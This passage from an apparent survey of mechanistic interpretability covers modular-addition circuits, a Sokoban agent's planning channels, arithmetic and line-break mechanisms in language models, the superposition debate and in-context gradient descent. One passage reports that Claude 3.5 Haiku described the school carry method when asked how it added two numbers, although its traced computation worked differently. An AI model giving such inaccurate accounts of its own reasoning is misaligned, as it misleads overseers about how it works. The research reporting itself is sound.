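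Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to prove an accuracy close to this figure with less computation. On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100 per cent. The proof based on permuted points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4 per cent on average. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent for every network.

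The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction for measuring heights varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. The guarantee averaged 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks without these faults. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have shown which networks had the faults.

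The guarantee of zero for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The account doesn't specify which value a neuron takes on each coset or how large the output weights are, and the program must use the worst case for anything an explanation omits. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. A high guarantee is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or that someone translated it badly.

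### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Explanations of modular addition had a similar gap. Zhong and colleagues had not explained how the neurons in Pizza double the midpoint's angle.

Yip and colleagues studied a network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 59. As before, t is the midpoint's angle, w(a+b)/2. Each neuron measures how far the midpoint lies along its own direction φ and passes the result to the logits as a wave in c. The phase of that wave is almost exactly 2φ. Because the neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, taken over all directions φ, is

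∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the wave the network needs. Even a few rectangles come fairly close. At t = 0 and c = 0 the exact area is 0.67, and eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart give 0.79, while sixteen give 0.69. This probably also explains why the 44 uneven ReLU terms that Zhong and colleagues listed in a simpler network added up to a cosine.

In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact area by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the circle. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this error without trying every input, but that limit was much higher than the measured error, at 48 to 70 per cent. The actual rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the team had no efficient way to calculate by how much, so their proof ignores the cancellation.

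In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. Of the circles in those 100 networks, 82 per cent had errors below 10 per cent. The explanation therefore describes many of the networks well, but not all of them.

It also explains the misleading fit to Clock. A typical neuron has a weaker wave at twice the frequency of its main one, and this second wave has the same function as the extra circles that Zhong and colleagues found. When Yip and colleagues analysed only the |z| half of ReLU, Pizza explained 99 per cent of the variance in its contribution, while Clock explained 85 per cent.

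### One scheme for Clock and Pizza?

McCracken and colleagues propose that both algorithms follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 form one coset, those that leave 10 when divided by 13 form another, and the answer is the number in both.

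This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus, which has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on one of the network's circles. With a modulus of 7 and k = 2, the numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron centred on 0 is active for 3, 0 and 4. Each neuron favours a group of possible answers, and combining several circles identifies a single answer.

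They prove two results, both for idealised neurons. The first assumes that each neuron's weights are perfect waves of a single frequency and that its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Under these assumptions, neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets that contain the correct answer, and neurons in later layers are active on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

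The second result concerns the number of circles. It assumes that the network chooses m frequencies at random and that its logits are the sum of one Clock wave per frequency. For a modulus n, the correct answer then beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten thousand times larger needs only 13. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

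The scheme explains why such different networks use a few circles, but it is too general to replace the more detailed accounts. The second theorem uses Clock logits, so it doesn't cover the input pairs on which Pizza is weak. Only the separate Clock and Pizza formulas predict which sums a network will get wrong when it has to rely on a single circle. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also fairly loose, because an exact remainder rules out most answers, while an approximate coset only makes some more likely than others.

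### A rebuilt network that outperforms the original

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97. In some runs, up to 30 per cent of the training answers were deliberately wrong. The networks memorised these answers and then did badly on new pairs of numbers.

In the networks trained on correct data, most neurons' input weights switched between a positive and a negative value, like a square wave. The weights for a and b add up to a clearly positive number only if both are positive. Such a neuron is active when a is in one set of numbers and b is in another, and it raises the scores of answers near the sum of the two sets' centres.

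Swaroop used Fourier analysis to extract each neuron's main frequency and the phases of its three sets of weights. Everything else was discarded. The rebuilt network had perfect square waves or cosines for its input weights, cosines for its output weights, equal amplitudes and no biases. These are the accuracies on new pairs:

| Trained network | Original | Rebuilt with square waves | Rebuilt with cosines |
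|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| 30% wrong answers, end of training | 0.40% | 95.82% | 94.32% |
| Correct answers, just after memorising | 0.00% | 85.20% | 80.97% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1 per cent accuracy, which is chance level, so the procedure does not produce the algorithm by itself. The noisy network did contain the frequencies and phases for modular addition.

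But the rebuilt network must disagree with the noisy one on at least 95 per cent of new pairs, so it is not a faithful account of what the noisy one computes. Nanda and colleagues' substitutions also improved on their original network, but that network already gave almost the same answers as the modified version. Rebuilding the noisy network removed whatever was producing its wrong answers, which is part of how it works. A full account would have to predict those wrong answers, including those it had memorised.

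The clean-up also contributes to the high scores. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases in networks that had just memorised their data, the rebuilt versions scored 37 to 63 per cent, compared with 67 to 86 per cent without them.

High accuracy is poor evidence for the square waves too, because cosines did nearly as well. Networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU don't learn square-wave weights, yet rebuilding them with square waves gave 100 per cent accuracy. Swaroop's direct comparison of the ReLU networks' weights with the two shapes is better evidence. With tanh instead of ReLU, the original network scored 99.6 per cent and the rebuilt one 0.8 per cent, because many output phases were half a turn from the expected value.

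### When two networks share an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from a result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. They also cite a 2025 proof that, under mild assumptions, any circuit counts as implementing an algorithm if investigators can match activations to the algorithm's steps in any way they like. An explanation therefore needs a fixed level of detail and limits on how its steps may correspond to parts of the network.

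They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The distance D between two explanations is the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Sun and Toneva prove limits on D from R, a measure of how badly each network's activations predict the other's by a linear formula:

(R − s) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ K₁ + K₂ + R + s + 2ω

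K₁ and K₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same explanation. The other terms come from the proof's assumptions:

- In each network, a linear formula can predict the outputs from each layer's activations, and the activations from the outputs, to within a fixed error. The two networks' outputs also differ by a limited amount on the task. The slack s is the sum of these limits.
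- A small change in the first network's circuit changes its summarised activations by at most L times as much.
- The activations reveal the parts of the circuit that determine D, to within an error of ω.
- For the upper limit, the second explanation must have a suitable implementation in the first network's architecture.

For example, if R is 0.5, s is 0.1 and L is 1, then D is at least 0.2. Very different activations can therefore prove that two explanations differ. Similar activations prove that the explanations are close only if K₁ and K₂ are small, meaning that each explanation leaves little freedom in how to implement it. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem leaves a lot of freedom, since both Clock and Pizza implement it, so the upper limit on D would probably be too loose to be useful.

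Sun and Toneva also give a practical test that doesn't require knowing the explanations. It involves making copies of each network, altering parts that don't affect the task, and checking whether a copy resembles its original more than it resembles the other network. If the two networks share an explanation, a copy should resemble both equally, and the score is close to 1. The score is close to 0 if copies always resemble their own original more.

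They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, with 100 networks for each. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the two that count. The test distinguished these broad families well, but for language models it relied on earlier studies to identify which parts could safely change.

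Many explanations of language models describe a more readable substitute for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which imitates the output of a layer of neurons. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate a guaranteed upper bound on how much the substitute can differ from the original for any input in a region around a given sentence. The region includes versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms.

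The guarantee covers one layer at a time because the method can't yet follow the region through a whole model. The researchers instead construct the region separately at each layer from that layer's activations. In GPT-2, the possible error grew in later layers. Errors also grew on deliberately chosen inputs, so loose calculations alone don't explain the increase.

Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with this guarantee in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. More may stay in practice, and some of the changes in which features are most active may reflect real differences in the model's computation, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

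## Larger networks, 2024–2026: a puzzle-playing agent and language models

Researchers can test a small addition network on every input, but a network that solves puzzles or processes language has too many possible inputs to try and too many weights to inspect by hand. They therefore usually explain one mechanism in such a network, then test the explanation by changing a few activations or weights and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

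### Channels that hold future moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that learned the game by trial and error. During training, the network gained points for solving levels and for putting boxes on targets, and lost a tenth of a point for each step. The training did not include any planning procedure, but six extra rounds of computation before the first move raise the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solves from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent.

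The network has three recurrent layers built from convolution kernels, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, for a total of 96. A channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board.

The team looked at all 96 channels and found that many of them represent future moves. In a box-right channel, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a box-down channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a box-right channel on the next two.

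Most of these maps are shifted a square or two from the true position on the board. For each channel, the team tried 25 possible shifts and kept the one that best matched the objects on the board and the moves that followed. They could compare channels only after making this correction.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network represents roughly the next ten moves in short-term channels and later moves in long-term channels. The second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term channel.

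The team counted 59 path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight pick out the next move and eight mainly mark targets and other objects. The team could not identify a meaning for the remaining 21.

To test this division, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps by setting their stored values to zero and recomputing them from the previous view of the board alone. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Some of this difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so the team also erased a random 37 of them. The solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the others also contribute.

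The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of earlier probes, which are small classifiers trained to read future moves from the network's activations:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
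| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The agent channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

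### How a plan grows from both ends

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the team could interpret the kernels that connect them. If a 3×3 kernel has one large weight, in the middle of its left column, each square receives the value of the square to its left. Activity in the channel then moves one square to the right, as a box does when it is pushed right.

Imagine a row of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 5. Kernels that read the image activate the box-right channel near the box and near the target. One set of kernels then extends the path forwards from the box, and another extends it backwards from the target. With made-up values of 1, the channel changes like this:

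| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. At targets, boxes and walls, negative contributions cancel the activity that would otherwise spread further.

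The clean pattern is an average of many kernels. The paper also shows the individual kernels for one direction, and most of them differ from the ideal. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the usual difference is a shift or an extra square or two. The average is a good summary of what the kernels do together. The team did not try replacing each kernel with the ideal version, which would have required a much stronger claim.

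### Dead ends and rival paths

A path that runs into a wall receives a negative value. The kernels that extend paths also carry this value back along the path, square by square, cancelling the path so that a weaker alternative can grow. In one level, the path from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value travelled back to an earlier junction, where the path took a different direction and eventually met the path from the box.

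When the researchers made the negative values near that wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The lower figure is weaker evidence against the idea that negative values weaken plans than it seems, because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses.

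One of these is choosing between paths. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a small early advantage grows until only one direction remains. The team built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. After they removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The network usually takes the shortest route. It could do this by comparing the lengths of complete routes, or by taking whichever route connects first, which is normally the shortest because paths grow at a steady speed. To test which, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network took the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The network therefore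 does not directly favor short routes, although its training penalized every step.

Searching from both ends is a standard technique called bidirectional search. An ordinary program would keep a list of positions to explore, while this network extends all its paths at once and removes bad ones with negative numbers. The network's algorithm is probably best described as an unfamiliar implementation of a known strategy.

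### Larger boards and other training runs

The network trained only on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. This suggested scaling up the kernels as a repair. Suppose, for illustration, that each extension keeps 0.8 of the previous value, so that 0.04 of the original is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 0.54. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, and the values grow instead of fading.

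Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory, and the network then solved a 40×40 level that it had failed before. They report a scaling factor of 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in their detailed account, which shows the plan at 1.4 stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity elsewhere. They used their explanation of the network to choose which weights to scale. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. On still larger boards, the plans faded again.

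The team also examined four networks trained from other random starting weights. An automatic method labelled channels that predicted future moves well enough. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, as well as kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most of them clearly showed the mutual suppression. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the team's own labels on the original network, so the channel counts are approximate.

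The account still leaves some of the agent's behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box, switches to another and returns to the first, and the team doesn't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Unlike M2,2, the agent has no formula that could replace the network or predict which levels it will fail.

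### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Language models have billions of weights and, unlike the puzzle-playing agent, no board that researchers can compare their activations with. Addition is a convenient task for studying them because researchers have already found several candidate algorithms in small networks.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used activation patching, which means running a model on one problem, replacing an activation with its value from another problem and measuring how the answer changes. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where later layers of neurons produce the answer. Keeping only these parts and setting everything else to its average preserved 96 per cent of the models' performance,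 as measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5 per cent) were enough.

The researchers then plotted each of these neurons' activations against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to different patterns in the inputs or the result. Each neuron acts as a rule of this kind, and it takes several rules together to give an answer. For 226 − 68, two rules whose ranges overlap between 150 and 165, plus a rule for results ending in 8, would leave only 158.

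Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are simple, separate and unordered. They conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the answers. A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when more than 60 per cent of the problems overlapped, so a neuron's label could be wrong for a sizeable minority of them.

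### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how the models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied Fourier analysis to its activations, as Nanda and colleagues had done with modular addition. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and added a period of 100, partly because it was also strong and partly because people count in tens. For numbers below 100, the activations also increased steadily along one direction.

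Together these make a generalised helix. For a number a, it has nine parts:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A table of fitted weights turns these nine values into a prediction of the model's activations. Adding 27 and 35 then means adding positions on each circle:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| 35 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
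| 62 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

The circles alone can't distinguish 62 from 162, because all four periods divide 100. The steadily increasing part can.

To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations for that number with the ones the helix predicts for the right number, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with inserting the model's real activations and with a nine-part summary from principal component analysis, a general method that keeps the directions with the most variation. These are the best results over all layers:

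| Task | Real activations | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The helix works better than the general summary for addition and subtraction but not for division, multiplication or solving the equation, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out. As a control, the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order. This helix had no effect on the answers, which shows that nine parts are too few to imitate an arbitrary set of activations.

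Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the addition uses the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for about 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. In some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b reproduced the activations at the last position better than a general summary with 27 parts.

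The helix for a + b is good evidence about what the model has computed by that point, but weaker evidence that it used Clock to get there. Pizza also produces waves in a + b, by a different method, and Yip and colleagues' network fitted the Clock formula closely without following it. Establishing that GPT-J uses Clock would require showing how neurons in layers 14 to 18 multiply the waves for a by the waves for b.

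### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Part of it comes from the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons one at a time, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe patterns across thousands of activations. The same neuron can fit both accounts. For example, take a neuron that receives a wave in the sum s and computes

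ReLU(cos(2π(s − 2)/10) − 0.9)

When s ends in 2, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.1. When s ends in 1 or 3, the cosine is only 0.81, so the activation is 0. Plotting the activation against s shows the rule "the sum ends in 2", while fitting waves to the neuron's input shows that the input comes from the circle with period 10.

Rules for ranges are harder to translate. A neuron that used only the circle with period 100 and responded to results from 150 to 180 would also respond from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If it doesn't, it must use something else, such as the steadily increasing part. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested addition with numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, so a mechanism that works for two-digit numbers might not work for larger ones.

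In a third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit from the 6 and the 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a final 5 give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

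These two paths resemble the helix. The last digit is the position on the circle with period 10, while the approximate size could come from the circle with period 100 and the increasing part. The paths also resemble a bag of two kinds of rules. The last-digit path could be a stored table of 100 digit pairs or a calculation with angles, and either would give the same 5. Another limit of this work, which Taufeeque and colleagues point out, is that each explanation comes from measured effects on a single prompt, whereas an analysis of weights applies to all inputs.

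Goodfire's later paper *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has an addition module that works on circular representations of numbers, and that the model also uses it to work out which month comes six months after August. This reuse favours a general procedure, because separate rules learned for arithmetic problems probably wouldn't help with calendars. But the model could turn the month into a number first and then apply the same rules, so the reuse doesn't show how the module adds.

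The models' mistakes could be better evidence of whether separate rules or angles produce the answers. GPT-J gets 19.5 per cent of additions below 100 wrong and Pythia-6.9B 22.8 per cent. Errors should be common where few rules overlap if the models use separate rules, or where the waves barely separate neighbouring answers if they use angles. Both teams used only correctly answered problems in their patching experiments, so these experiments cannot show which prediction is right.

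### Counting characters to break a line

In text with a fixed line width, a writer starts a new line when the next word won't fit. A language model has to do this from a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence doesn't directly give the length of each token in characters or the width of the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

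The model counts the characters since the last line break by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Features obtained from a substitute for the model's own neurons each respond to a certain stretch of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, the brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

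A curve is useful because attention calculates each matching score as a product of two lists of numbers. The score should be high when the current count is close to the line width. If the model stored both as plain quantities, a count of 35 would score higher with a width of 60 than with a width of 40, because 60 is larger. On a circle with 100 places, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, so it is highest when they coincide. Rotating one of them by five places moves the peak to the point where five characters are left. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist it this way to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

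The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities at right angles, like the axes of a graph. A straight line then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long, so a simple weighted sum can tell them apart. With 5 characters left and a 7-character word, the word is 2 characters too long, and the model starts a new line of text.

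Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account by changing activations. They also used it to find character sequences that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length. An explanation that only summarised the model's behaviour on ordinary text would have given them no reason to try these sequences.

It isn't clear how widely the mechanism applies. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. It also found features whose automatically written descriptions missed what the features tracked, which is an easy mistake when a feature tracks position instead of topic.

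### How superposition obscures the weights

In the Sokoban network, researchers could read a kernel because they knew what the channels at both ends meant. Superposition would prevent this because each neuron could have several unrelated meanings. Suppose one neuron is active on French text and also on prices, and a later neuron promotes both greetings and digits. A weight of +2 between them might connect French with greetings, prices with digits, or both. If each neuron has five meanings, a single weight can stand for 25 possible connections.

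A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because it could be the sum of a useful +2 and an equally useful −2. If the +2 is there for French greetings, it will also make prices promote greetings, unless other neurons cancel this side effect. Some weights would therefore exist only to correct others, and discarding small weights to simplify the analysis could break the mechanism.

This is why many researchers stopped interpreting neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders or transcoders. Arora and colleagues found that plain neurons are just as sparse, and used this finding to build a tool that traces circuits directly through neurons.

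### Single neurons reconsidered, autumn 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the main evidence for superposition. In 2020, he and Olah had described a neuron in InceptionV1 as responding to a mixture of unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. If so, it should also respond to other pointed objects, and it does respond to the corners of pool tables. Round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision two weeks later added that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

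Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, as superposition would predict. If so, some later neuron would have to recover the car feature from those dog neurons, but he found none that did. He attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to architectural problems. He retrained the network with improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

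For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and in Qwen3-32B he estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons seem to acquire extra meanings by branching from an earlier one. One began by detecting "iy", went on to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't comparable. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new analysis of GPT-2 XL, which interpreted about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

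These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. An investigator who looks for a common theme will often find one, so it is better to test whether a description predicts anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would be active on a given passage. That model was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing activating passages from random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the agents used the descriptions to write new passages, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

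Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, though usually only a few.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, this neuron seems to mix religion and computer security, and an automatic description of those inputs never mentioned John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.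 A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

If these findings hold, they remove part of the difficulty of reading weights. An investigator can start from what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and is less likely to find 25 possible meanings in a single weight. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

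IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of the examples still seem to mix meanings. He also worries that neurons that make sense individually could do something unexpected in combination.

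The work on addition gives this second objection some support. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91 per cent of the important neurons, yet researchers still disagree about whether those neurons carry out one algorithm or many unrelated rules. The weak activations may also matter. A 2.9 per cent increase in loss is small for a language model as a whole, but an algorithm's rare mistakes can depend on very small quantities, as they did in M2,2.

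## Numerical methods extracted from transformers, 2025–2026

A group based at Boston University trained small transformers on linear algebra problems, then replaced them with formulas. They described each layer with a few numbers and developed the resulting formulas into two programs, EAGLE and RAPID, which run without any network. Researchers can't replace a language model with a formula, although they can explain parts of its arithmetic.

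Both programs come from networks trained for in-context learning. Such a network receives solved examples in its input and has to answer a new case without changing its weights. The input might contain the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the number 3. The next input follows a different rule, so the network has to learn a general method for working out the rule instead of memorising answers.

### Gradient descent inside attention

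One early proposal was that the method is gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear attention, which uses the matching scores directly instead of converting them into shares that add up to 1. For a query q, a single layer can compute

prediction = (η/N) × the sum of yᵢ·(xᵢ·q) over the N examples

Here xᵢ·q is the matching score and yᵢ is the value that attention passes on. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η, starting from a model that always predicts 0, gives exactly the same sum. For the pairs above and the query 3, the sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. With η = 0.4 and N = 2, the prediction is 6, which is correct.

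The hand-built weights show only that attention can carry out gradient descent. To test whether trained attention does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer and examined the products of its weight matrices. The products were nearly diagonal and matched those of the hand-built version after one correction for scale. Averaging the trained and hand-built weights also left the loss unchanged.

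Networks with several layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. The researchers could match them with a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

The columns of X are the example inputs, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. For a five-layer network, one learning rate and one γ per layer gave almost perfect agreement. Averaging the weights usually failed for this network, which the researchers attributed to scale factors that can shift between layers.

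The change to the inputs helps because it brings the singular values of the input matrix closer together. These values are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions, and its condition number is the largest divided by the smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, because a learning rate low enough for the most stretched direction makes almost no progress in the least stretched one. The GD++ transformation turns a singular value s into s(1 − γs²), which shrinks large values more than small ones.

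### From weight tables to EAGLE

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) gave linear transformers a more general task. Each input is a matrix in four blocks, with A and C in the top row and B and D below them. The network sees zeros in place of D and has to predict D. This is possible because B = WA and D = WC for the same unknown matrix W. If A, B and C are the single numbers 2, 6 and 5, then W is 3 and D must be 15. Predicting from examples is a special case, in which A holds the example inputs, B their answers and C the query.

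In the actual task, A had 18 rows and 18 columns, D had two of each, and the condition number was around 1,000. The researchers added noise to half of the matrices. They then simplified the trained network in steps:

1. Remove attention heads. Going from eight heads per layer to one had little effect on the error.
2. Multiply the weight tables in pairs. Linear attention uses its query and key tables only through their product, and the same is true of its value and output tables. Both products were almost diagonal.
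3. Clean up the products. The researchers set every entry below 1.5 times the table's average size to zero, and grouped the rest into clusters of equal value. They checked that the predictions stayed about as good.
4. Name the numbers that are left. The query–key product has one value, α₁, for the columns that hold A and B, and zero for the columns that hold C and D. The value–output product has α₂ for the first set of columns and α₃ for the second.
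5. Compare the layers. The products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ change from layer to layer in proportion to ρ = 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A.

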